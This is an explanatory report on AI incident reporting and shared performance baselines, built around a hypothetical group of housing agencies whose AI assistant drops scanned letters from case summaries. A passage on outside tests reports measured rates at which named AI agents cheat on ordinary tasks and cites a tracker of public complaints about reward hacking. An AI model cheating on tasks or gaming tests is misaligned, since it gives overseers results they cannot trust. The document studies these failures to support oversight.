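The privilege doesn't cover medical records or other original documents, and a hospital can't protect an existing document by sending a copy to its PSO. If an AI tool drops a drug allergy from a patient's notes, the patient's lawyer can still obtain the notes but not the hospital's analysis of why the tool dropped it. This is a sensible compromise, because the injured patient keeps the evidence while the hospital can be frank about causes. A housing agency can't use the privilege, because the law covers only health care.

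PSOs have worked better locally than nationally. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the US health department's inspector general, reports that in 2019 over half of acute care hospitals worked with a PSO, and nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. Some PSOs are also large. The one run by the health care analytics company Press Ganey analyzed 870,733 safety events from 194 health systems for its 2026 summary. But a lesson reaches the whole country only if PSOs pass their data to a national network of databases, and only 3 to 13 PSOs did so in any year from 2010 to 2022. For comparison, there were 108 PSOs in 2023.

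HHS OIG traced the shortfall to several causes. Definitions of harm vary, some hospitals still doubt that the privilege will hold, and a hospital may have to describe the same event differently for several bodies. One PSO said the data its members send to Medicare about patients' falls are of little use for preventing falls, because Medicare collects them to adjust payments. Hospitals' own systems had also missed 49% of the events that harmed patients, and the privilege helps only with events that someone recorded.

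ORX gives banks a stronger reason to contribute. A group of banks founded it in 2002, and members that send in data on their losses get the combined data back. A bank that has never suffered a large payment error can see what such errors cost others. International capital rules also gave big banks a reason to want outside figures. The pool is worth far more to each member than the $50 in the earlier example.

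The €20,000 threshold keeps the work manageable but would exclude most of the failures that concern the housing agencies. If 75 hours of rereading costs an agency €3,000 a month, 20 agencies together lose €60,000 a month, but no single agency's loss is near the threshold.

ISACs work quickly because their members can use a warning at once. If one company reports the address of a server that sends malicious email, the others can block it the same day. Admitting to an attack by criminals is also less embarrassing than admitting that your own staff approved bad summaries. A 2015 US law protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share data about cyber threats, but it wouldn't cover a report about skipped letters. The law also lapsed for six weeks in late 2025 before Congress extended it, so a company should check that it is in force before relying on it.

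### AI safety reports from American hospitals

The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) brings together health systems, technology companies and patient advocates. In September 2025 they published joint guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. One of its seven elements is "voluntary, blinded reporting" of AI safety events, in which a hospital reports in confidence to an independent organization that shares the lesson without naming the hospital.

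Guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) covers near misses, unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and major drops in performance after an update. Such a drop may harm nobody, so the guidance covers some quiet underperformance as well as dangerous errors. The two organizations advise hospitals to report through existing channels, such as patient safety organizations, and argue that voluntary reporting avoids rules that could hold back innovation. They cite CHAI's planned Health AI Registry as an example of how this could work.

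So far the registry seems to have a different purpose. In *Building Trust, Together* (February 2026), CHAI described it as a public registry for model cards (short descriptions of an AI tool's intended use and limits), with a common way for vendors and health systems to submit information. The description doesn't mention reports of safety events.

The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in June 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists five areas of standards: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. Event reporting may well come under monitoring, but it no longer has its own heading. It also isn't one of the eight elements of CHAI's accompanying playbooks, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint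 Commission Launches Certification*. The Joint Commission would also have trouble checking what hospitals report, because the 2005 law bars accrediting bodies from making a hospital reveal its communications with a PSO.

ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, has taken confidential reports of faulty medical devices since 1972, and in August 2026 it began accepting reports of AI errors too, including those staff catch before they reach a patient. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about serious hazards. Its chief executive told a conference that it had begun to receive AI reports by November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). It doesn't appear to have published any lessons from them by early December.

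Older reporting systems contain little about AI. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), which runs Pennsylvania's reporting system, found very few reports that described AI as causing or contributing to an event. It warned that the true number could be higher, since staff may not mention AI or the name of an AI product. The Veterans Affairs inspectors had the same problem when their search for AI found nothing.

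AI errors in hospitals are probably much more common than these reports suggest. ECRI surveyed 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% weren't sure. Eleven people, about 9%, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and doesn't give an error rate, but if 11 respondents know of such cases, a large state's database should contain more than a handful.

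Hospitals can make AI errors easier to find by adding an AI flag to their ordinary safety reports, as Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has done (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, *AI Safety in Health Systems*, 2026). When somebody ticks the flag, a clinician from the AI team joins the review. Duke also keeps a separate list of AI problems that aren't safety events, such as tools that are hard to use or fit badly into staff's work. Many failures too small for a safety report belong on such a list, but most hospitals' safety systems have no place for them. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, also encourages AI flags. In 2026, clinicians in one of its quality programs can get credit for adding an AI field that covers near misses, according to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*.

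### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They describe each system by seven choices. The last column of the table applies these choices to the 20 housing agencies.

| Choice | Options | For the housing agencies |
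|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders, governments | Caseworkers and coordinators report to a neutral body |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and rights, since a late repair can involve both |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard in real use, near miss or harm | Everything short of serious harm |
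| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that somebody can phone with questions |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing with every customer |

The choice of goal largely determines the other choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals, because penalties discourage frank reports. They suggest building a separate system for each goal.

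Wei and Heim are cautious about copying aviation's reporting system, which NASA runs. American railroads tried a similar one, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it didn't work. AI developers may be just as reluctant to join, since they compete fiercely and guard details of their models. General-purpose models also cause problems in many industries at once, so no single industry has all the relevant reports. Wei and Heim didn't compare costs with benefits, and their cases can't prove that a system suited to dams or pesticides would work for office software.

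In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed combining three reporting channels. Organizations would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the public could also submit reports. One authority would set minimum requirements for all three channels, and agencies and nonprofits could adapt these requirements to their own fields. An independent board would investigate the most significant incidents. CSET based the proposal partly on American health care, where relying on voluntary reports had left incidents out and produced data that nobody could compare.

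The public channel matters because if nobody at the housing agency notices a missing letter, only the tenant waiting for the repair knows that something has gone wrong. She probably won't know that AI was involved, so the form should include questions about the delay, and the agency should work out the cause.

When CSET wrote, the United States had no significant AI reporting laws. California and New York have since passed laws for frontier developers, but there is still no general voluntary channel for ordinary deployers. Anyone who builds one should learn from American cybersecurity, where Wei and Heim report that 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. The channel would also need a rule that nobody may use a voluntary report to punish an organization for filing a mandatory one late. Otherwise, an agency that reports a near miss in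 March creates evidence against itself if a tenant is hurt in June.

### Who should receive the report?

Of the possible recipients of a report, only a regulator can order somebody to act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that reports of harm could help existing regulators use their powers and show where they need new ones. Mandatory reporting can also reduce harm. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average where companies had to report data breaches to the state attorney general, possibly because companies became more careful.

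The same research found that some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. A housing agency might look for similar exceptions if it had to tell a regulator about every bad summary. Regulators may also be reluctant to invite reports that make their own oversight look poor. They are the right people to tell about serious harm, but few agencies would send them a frank account of a tool that was only disappointing.

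As in aviation, people will probably report more freely to an independent body that can't fine them. ECRI also gives each sender the results of its investigation, which makes a report worth more to the sender than the $50 in the earlier example. But an independent body can't force a vendor to fix anything, and somebody has to pay for it. PSOs, for instance, receive no federal money for their work as PSOs. The railroads' experience shows that independence isn't enough if members see no results.

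An industry club such as ORX can require its members to contribute and can agree on definitions that suit their work. But it may exclude the organizations that most need help, such as a small housing agency with one overworked coordinator, which may not be able to pay the fee or meet the reporting standard. Lessons can also stay inside the club. Members that compete have to keep prices and sales plans out of their discussions, or they could break antitrust law.

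The AI product's vendor is the easiest recipient to reach and the only one that can repair the file transfer for all 20 agencies at once. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. But a vendor that fears losing sales has little reason to tell its other customers about the fault. It could fix the transfer quietly, and the other agencies would never learn that months of their old summaries lack letters.

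The vendor also sees only part of the problem. With 20 customers each drafting 500 summaries a month, it may have logs of 10,000 summaries and could count every attachment its software skipped, but it can't tell which letter concerned a sick child in a damp bedroom. The agency knows about the child but sees only its own 500 summaries.

A rarer fault might affect one summary in 2,000, and caseworkers might notice and report one case in five. Each agency would then file a report about once every 20 months, by which time the caseworker who filed the last one may have left. Together, the 20 agencies would file about one a month, so somebody reading all the reports would have about six to compare after half a year.

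The agencies would probably do best to send one form to both the vendor and an independent body. The vendor can start on the repair while the independent body looks for the same fault elsewhere and checks that other customers hear about it. A single form also spares the coordinator the duplicate work that hospitals complain about. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center similarly takes reports of spills, railroad accidents and other incidents at one contact point and passes them to the right agencies. If a tenant suffers serious harm, the agency should also tell whichever authority the law names.

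Customers can get part of this without a new institution. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to require vendors to highlight version changes that may affect patients' safety, and they list vendors' user groups among the places where hospitals already exchange lessons. The housing agencies could add a contract term requiring the vendor to tell every customer about a fault within ten working days of confirming it. Twenty agencies negotiating together have a better chance of getting this term than one small agency alone.

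They would also need to agree on how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether harm from one model across many separate deployments is one incident or many, and leave the question open. For skipped letters, the independent body could record one fault and list every agency that has it. The vendor would then have one repair to make, and anyone reading the record could see how many agencies had the problem.

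### What an anonymous report has to keep

The details that make a confidential report useful can also identify its author, and a report without them may help nobody. For example, "An AI tool omitted a document" identifies no one, but other organizations can't learn anything useful from it. Sidhu and colleagues write that investigators need to know both how people used the system and what the organization had changed, approved or assumed.

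But the details that explain a fault often differ from those that identify a person or an office. The coordinator's failure record could change as follows before other agencies see it.

| In the agency's failure record | In the version for other agencies |
|---|---|
| October 14, 2026 | Last quarter of 2026 |
| The agency's name | A public housing agency |
| A doctor's warning about mold and one tenant's lung disease | A medical letter that affects how urgent a repair is |
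| Office assistant 8.3, running on model version 5.1 | No change |
| The software didn't send scanned letters to the model | No change |
| 6 of 40 random drafts lacked a scanned letter | No change |
| No required check would have caught the omission | No change |

The shared version describes the fault in almost full detail but omits nearly everything about the tenant. Another agency can then supply the missing context by testing its own system. Its coordinator puts a scanned letter into a file, asks the assistant for a summary several times and checks whether the letter appears in the summaries, which takes perhaps ten minutes. Two agencies with the same software can often reproduce the same fault, whereas airlines can't repeat a near collision to check a pilot's report. An anonymous report that clearly describes what to test therefore doesn't have to prove that the other agency has the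 problem.

The independent body should phone the coordinator and ask its questions before it deletes her name, as NASA does with pilots. PSOs can keep an identifiable report under the legal privilege and release a version that identifies nobody, although the privilege no longer covers the released version. Written accounts are worth keeping alongside the categories on the form, because a new kind of failure won't fit the old categories. AHRQ, the federal agency that oversees PSOs, used AI to look for common themes in the free text of 57,234 hospital reports that didn't fit its standard event types, according to its *NPSD Data Spotlights*. Software could search in much the same way for AI errors that nobody had labeled.

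Anonymous reports lose some context. An author can't easily explain that the fault went unnoticed because one manager discouraged complaints, since everyone at the agency would recognize him. Readers also can't judge how careful the author was, so the independent body should say whether it checked the claim or is only passing it on. If only one agency in the country uses the assistant for files in Navajo, no wording will hide which agency reported a fault in them. The independent body should then get the agency's consent before publishing, or send the report only to the vendor.

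## Shared performance baselines for the same model

A shared performance baseline is a result for a named model version on a named task, measured in the same way by several deployers. The coordinator can learn from another agency's report that the assistant skips scanned letters, but the report won't show her whether 9 incomplete drafts out of 40 is normal for the product or a sign that her own agency has set it up badly. To find out, she needs figures from other customers who have measured the same thing.

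### What a baseline has to specify

"Our error rate is 5%" is of little use to another agency, because the rate could be per draft or per sentence and could apply to any month's version of the product. A usable baseline has six parts. One is the denominator, the number of times the system was used, which is needed to turn a count of failures into a rate.

| Part | Entry for the 20 housing agencies | What can go wrong without it |
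|---|---|---|
| Task | Draft a case summary for the repairs manager from a complete case file | One agency includes summaries of phone calls, which are easier |
| Sample | 40 files per agency, picked at random from the month's 500 | Staff pick the drafts they remember, which tend to be the bad ones |
| Scoring rule | A draft fails if it omits any medical fact that affects how urgent a repair is | One agency accepts "tenant has health issues" and another doesn't |
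| Model version | Office assistant 8.3, running on model version 5.1 | Results from before and after an update get mixed together |
| Settings | Standing instructions, length limit and file transfer | An agency that asks for 100-word summaries seems to have a worse product |
| Denominator | 40 drafts checked, out of 500 produced | Nobody can tell whether nine failures is a lot |

The scoring rule usually causes the most trouble. Before they pool anything, two agencies should score the same 20 drafts separately. If they disagree about four, scoring alone could produce a gap of up to 20 percentage points between their results, nearly as large as the fault they are trying to measure. In that case, they should rewrite the rule and repeat the test.

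The agencies also have to decide when to test with real files and when to use invented ones. A shared set of invented files lets every agency test the product on the same material without anyone seeing a tenant's records, and scoring is quick because whoever wrote the files knows which medical notes each one contains. But invented files tend to be tidier than real ones, so a product may do well on them and still fail tenants. The agencies could use the invented files to compare products and versions, and a random sample of real files to find out how often their own summaries are incomplete.

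The agency should also score some summaries that caseworkers wrote without the assistant. Caseworkers surely left out medical notes before they had it, and nobody at the agency has counted how often.

### Tests run by outsiders

Public benchmarks also give results for named models on set tasks, but deployers don't choose the tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. An agency can reasonably conclude that models have become far better at long projects, but neither score shows how often an office assistant will drop a doctor's note.

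In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how new models perform on its own tests. Gray Swan says its researchers write the tests and keep the questions private so that they stay out of training data. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A baseline labeled only "Gemini 4" would therefore combine two models, one of which cheated more than twice as often as the other.

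Tests like these, which a housing agency could never afford to run itself, are a good way to decide which models to try. But Gray Swan tests models in its own scenarios, and no outside test of the model alone would find the agency's most common fault, which is in the software that sends case files to the model.

Another tracker, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, lists 3,607 incidents in which people complained publicly about an AI agent's behavior. About 79% of them did negligible or minor damage, so the collection includes many failures that no authority would want to hear about. An AI model sorted the reports, and the site describes them as unverified. The number of uses they came from is also unknown, so they don't give a failure rate. The record would be alarming if that number were 100,000, but remarkably good if it were a billion.

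### How pooling reveals rare faults

Suppose the assistant attributes one tenant's illness to another tenant in one summary out of 2,000. The chance that a fault with rate *q* occurs at least once in *N* summaries is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. The chance of at least one such error in a month is therefore 22% for one agency with 500 summaries, and 99% for 20 agencies with 10,000 summaries between them.

If caseworkers again notice only a fifth of these faults, the chance that anyone notices one during the month falls to 5% at a single agency and 63% across all 20. After three months, the chances rise to 14% and 95%.

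Better checking helps, but less than pooling does. If caseworkers noticed half of the faults instead of a fifth, one agency's monthly chance would rise from 5% to 12%, and the group's from 63% to 92%.

Pooling also makes estimates of common faults more precise. If all 20 agencies checked 40 drafts each and found the same share incomplete as the coordinator did, 180 of the 800 drafts would be incomplete. The plausible range for the true rate would narrow from 11–38% to 20–25%.

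These calculations assume that the fault is equally likely everywhere. Suppose instead that it happens only with letters in Portuguese, and that one agency receives nearly all of them. All five of the group's faults each month would occur at that agency. On its own, it would have a 63% chance of noticing one, and the other 19 agencies' data would add nothing. The pooled rate of 1 in 2,000 would also hide the rate of 1 in 100 there. The group should therefore track results for each type of file as well as the total.

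### Is one agency worse than the rest?

An agency can also use a baseline to diagnose its own problems. Suppose the other agencies find the wrong apartment number in 0.4% of summaries. The coordinator checks all 500 of her agency's summaries and finds six such errors, when she expected about two. At the baseline rate, an agency would find six or more by chance about 1.7% of the time, so she has good reason to look for a fault in her agency's setup.

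Anyone who picks out the worst result among all 20 agencies should be more cautious. Even if every agency has the same true rate, there is a 28% chance that at least one will look this bad, and a newspaper ranking would probably name that agency even though it was only unlucky.

The group could raise the threshold, for example from six errors to eight, which would reduce the chance of a false alarm for at least one of the 20 agencies to about 2%. But it would then miss more real problems. An agency with a true error rate of 1.2%, three times the baseline, would reach six errors in 55% of months and eight in only 26%.

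It is better to treat six errors as a reason to check that agency's summaries the next month. The 1.7% applies again because the group has now named the agency in advance. If the agency has six errors in the second month too, bad luck is a poor explanation.

Even a real difference may come from the files rather than from how the agency set up the product. The next table compares medical omissions at two agencies with different workloads.

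| | Long files | Short files | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 20 of 100 (20%) | 8 of 400 (2%) | 28 of 500 (5.6%) |
| Agency B | 45 of 300 (15%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 47 of 500 (9.4%) |

Agency B does better on both long and short files, but its overall rate is much worse because it has three times as many long ones. If both agencies had equal numbers of long and short files, A's rate would be 11% and B's 8%. Statisticians call this adjustment standardization. It works only if the agencies record what makes a file difficult and their tasks are basically alike, so a result for legal letters can't be adjusted into a baseline for repair summaries.

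### When every customer has the same fault

Comparing customers doesn't reveal a fault they all share. If the assistant omits 7.5% of typed medical notes at every agency, each agency's result looks normal.

Researchers call widespread reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that all grow the same crop and lose it to the same disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modeled employers who could rank job applicants with a shared algorithm or use their own judgment. Each employer might do better by adopting the algorithm because it is more accurate, but the overall quality of hiring can fall when they all adopt it. If the algorithm underrates an applicant, every employer underrates her, whereas employers using their own judgment would make different mistakes and one of them might hire her.

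How much harm this does is less clear. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related model of a hiring market and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that model, but left the question open for others. Overall welfare can also look acceptable even if the same people lose out every time.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) compares how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. Suppose two office assistants each omit a medical note from 10% of files. If their errors are unrelated, both will fail on about 1% of files. If both fail on 6%, joint failures are six times as common as they would be if the errors were unrelated. In the study, systems trained on the same data had more similar outcomes, but results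 for systems built on the same general-purpose model were mixed. An agency therefore can't tell from a shared model alone whether two products have the same faults.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023) found such shared failures among deployed systems in several settings. Improving individual models mostly did not reduce them. A comparison of AI systems with dermatologists showed that difficulty for humans explained only part of the pattern.

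The systems in these studies are older than today's models, and sorting applicants or images is quite different from summarizing case files. Still, the finding about improvement is a useful warning that a new version could raise the assistant's average score while still failing the same tenants, such as those whose doctors write by hand.

Shared faults matter most when an agency buys one AI tool to check another. If the two products in the example failed independently, both would fail on 5 of the agency's 500 summaries a month. With a joint failure rate of 6%, both would fail on 30. Before paying for the second tool, the coordinator should run the same test files through both and count the shared failures. The 20 agencies should also include handwritten summaries and a product with a different model in their baseline. Otherwise, they will learn only that their results are similar.

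### Detecting a change that nobody announced

A baseline applies only to the product on the day of the test. The product can change without a new version number or, as with OpenAI's April 2025 update, without advance notice. A vendor can also rewrite the standing instructions or replace the file transfer without changing the model. Any of these changes could make an earlier result wrong.

The contract can require notice of changes, but the agency should also test for them. The simplest method is to run the same 40 invented files through the model every month with the same instructions and compare the results file by file.

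For example, suppose 31 of the 40 summaries were complete in October and 24 were complete in November. If the product had not changed, totals at least this far apart would occur about 9% of the time. The coordinator can also see that eight files went from complete to incomplete and one went the other way. If the product had not changed, each of those nine files would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The comparison by file is more informative because it leaves out the files whose results stayed the same.

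She could also track features unrelated to errors, such as the average length of summaries or how often they contain headings. A sudden drop from 300 words to 220 suggests something has changed, even if the summaries still include every medical note. The drop doesn't show whether the product is better or worse, so she would then have to score the drafts.

Other agencies' results help her find the cause. If the summaries get shorter at all 20 agencies in the same week, the vendor or the model's provider probably changed something. If only her agency's summaries get shorter, she should ask who has edited its instructions. If each agency runs its monthly test on a different working day, the group gets a new result almost every working day without anyone doing extra work.

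Pooling is particularly useful for faults that affect only some requests, as the server problems at Anthropic did in 2025. If a fault affects 1% of requests at random, there is a 67% chance that it will miss all 40 of one agency's test files, but well under a 1% chance that it will miss all 800 files across 20 agencies. The affected summaries still have to be bad enough to fail the test, so subtle damage could go unnoticed for longer.

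The same tests can reveal an unannounced fix, which may mean that a lesson has expired.

### One product, several verdicts

British public bodies have produced the nearest thing to a shared baseline for office work. Several tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and reached different conclusions.

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the largest of the early trials, which ran from September 30 to December 31, 2024, with 20,000 staff in 12 organizations. It reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. This figure comes from 7,115 users, who each chose a range of minutes from a list. The analysts took the middle of each range and counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes, which may understate the largest savings. But the lowest option was "none or less than 5 minutes", so users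 whom Copilot slowed down could not report it.

The Department for Business and Trade took part in that trial and also evaluated its own 1,000 licenses. For its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 users kept diaries for a week, recording how long each task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The analysts then counted time as lost if users spent it on output they didn't use or on tasks they did only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. The adjustment is sensible for unused output but rather harsh on new tasks, since some of them may have been worth doing.

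The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (of 5) | Accuracy without (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
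| Analyzing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are far too few to settle anything, and the department treats these results only as a supplement to the diaries. But the results show how much the choice of measure matters. In the cross-government survey, users reported saving 19 minutes on presentations, and the Government Digital Service suggested that more training could increase the savings. The diaries showed no saving after adjustment. In the observed sessions, people with Copilot made slides almost eight minutes faster, but the slides were much less accurate. A manager who saw only the survey would encourage staff to make more slides with Copilot, but would probably tell them to wait after watching the sessions.

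The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive, although its diaries imply a saving close to the figure of 26 minutes a day. Multiplying each task's adjusted saving by the number of times people recorded it gives about two hours per person that week, or roughly 25 minutes per working day. The conclusions differ mainly because the department also asked how staff used the time they saved. It collected little data on that question, so its finding is only weak evidence that Copilot failed to raise productivity.

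Judging Copilot by user satisfaction would lead to a third conclusion. In the cross-government trial, 82% of users said they wouldn't want to go back to working without Copilot. In the business department, 72% were satisfied, although 22% had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact. Because that 22% is a share of people rather than outputs, other organizations can't use it as a baseline error rate.

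Both studies also had survey responses from only about a third of license holders. If everyone else had saved no time, the average time saved would fall to about 9 minutes a day in the cross-government trial and 8 in the business department. The true averages are probably higher, since some people who didn't respond must have found Copilot useful.

Later evaluations were designed to correct some of these problems. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without licenses. After adjusting for differences such as grade, job and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The comparison group is an improvement, but the department gave licenses to volunteers and nominees, took no measurements before the trial and relied on self-reports. The trial also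 left out frontline staff, so its result provides little evidence about jobcentres.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, allocated 3,000 Copilot licenses at random. It estimated that users saved about 60 minutes per full-time week, or 12 minutes a day, after adjusting for uneven use and for who answered the survey, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. This is the most cautious of the estimates, but it also relies on users' reports rather than timed work.

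| Evaluation | Basis of the estimate | Minutes saved per day |
|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Users' own estimates, no comparison group | 26 |
| Department for Business and Trade | Diaries, minus unused output and new tasks | About 25, calculated from its task averages |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Users compared with non-users | 19 |
| HMRC, as reported by Collab365 Spaces | Random licenses, adjusted for use and survey response | About 12 |

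The estimates get smaller as the methods get stricter, but the methods may not explain all of the difference. The organizations do different work, and Copilot changed over time. None of the headline figures comes with a model version, so nobody can separate the effect of a better model from the effect of a tougher evaluation. The tested products are also out of date, so a department choosing software for 2027 shouldn't rely on any of the four figures.

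NHS England is now giving Copilot to 505,000 staff, after a trial with 30,000 people reported a saving of 43 minutes a day (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*). If all 505,000 save 43 minutes, the health service gains about 362,000 hours per working day. At HMRC's 12 minutes, it would gain 101,000. Tax officials and nurses have different jobs, so HMRC's figure can't be used to correct the NHS's. But the two estimates differ by 261,000 hours a day, enough for the NHS to easily justify timing a few hundred randomly chosen tasks with and without Copilot.

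A shared baseline would not have required a much bigger effort in 2024. The Government Digital Service already had 12 organizations answering the same questions. If each had also watched 11 people do the same four tasks, as the business department did, the government would have had results from 132 people, all scored the same way.

### Gaming, confidentiality and contracts

A vendor that knows the test files can tune its product to them. The agencies can guard against this by keeping some files private, as Gray Swan does with its questions, and replacing a few each month. If the assistant handles 98% of the old files correctly but only 80% of equally difficult new ones, the vendor has probably seen the old ones.

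Deployers can cheat too. An agency that fears looking bad may leave out its messiest files, or run the test three times and submit the best result. An independent body could make this harder by choosing the random file numbers after the month ends and asking each agency to state in advance how many drafts it will score. Keeping the results out of league tables and managers' performance reviews would help even more, because agencies would then gain little by cheating.

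Baselines need less confidential detail than failure reports. An agency has to send only its counts, the product version, the settings and the types of file. But published totals can still reveal a single agency's results. Suppose the group publishes 190 failures in 9,500 summaries from 19 agencies, and then 240 failures in 10,000 after another agency joins. Anyone can subtract and see that the new agency had 50 failures in 500 summaries. The group could prevent this by publishing only at fixed intervals and waiting until several new agencies have joined.

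The software contract may be a bigger obstacle, because some licenses forbid customers to publish performance tests without the vendor's consent. Programmers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests in the 1980s annoyed Oracle. Vendors reasonably worry about tests that use an old version or bad settings, but a baseline that records the version and settings largely addresses this. A broad confidentiality clause could also cover results that an agency sends privately to other customers, so the coordinator should ask a lawyer before sharing any.

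The best time to deal with this is before the agencies renew their licenses. They could ask for the right to share results with one another and with the independent body, and offer the vendor ten working days to point out mistakes before anything is published. If the vendor refuses, the agencies can still exchange the invented files and the scoring rule, which belong to them, and each could run the test privately. They would lose the advantages of pooling results, but a small agency would at least get a test that someone else had already written and tried.
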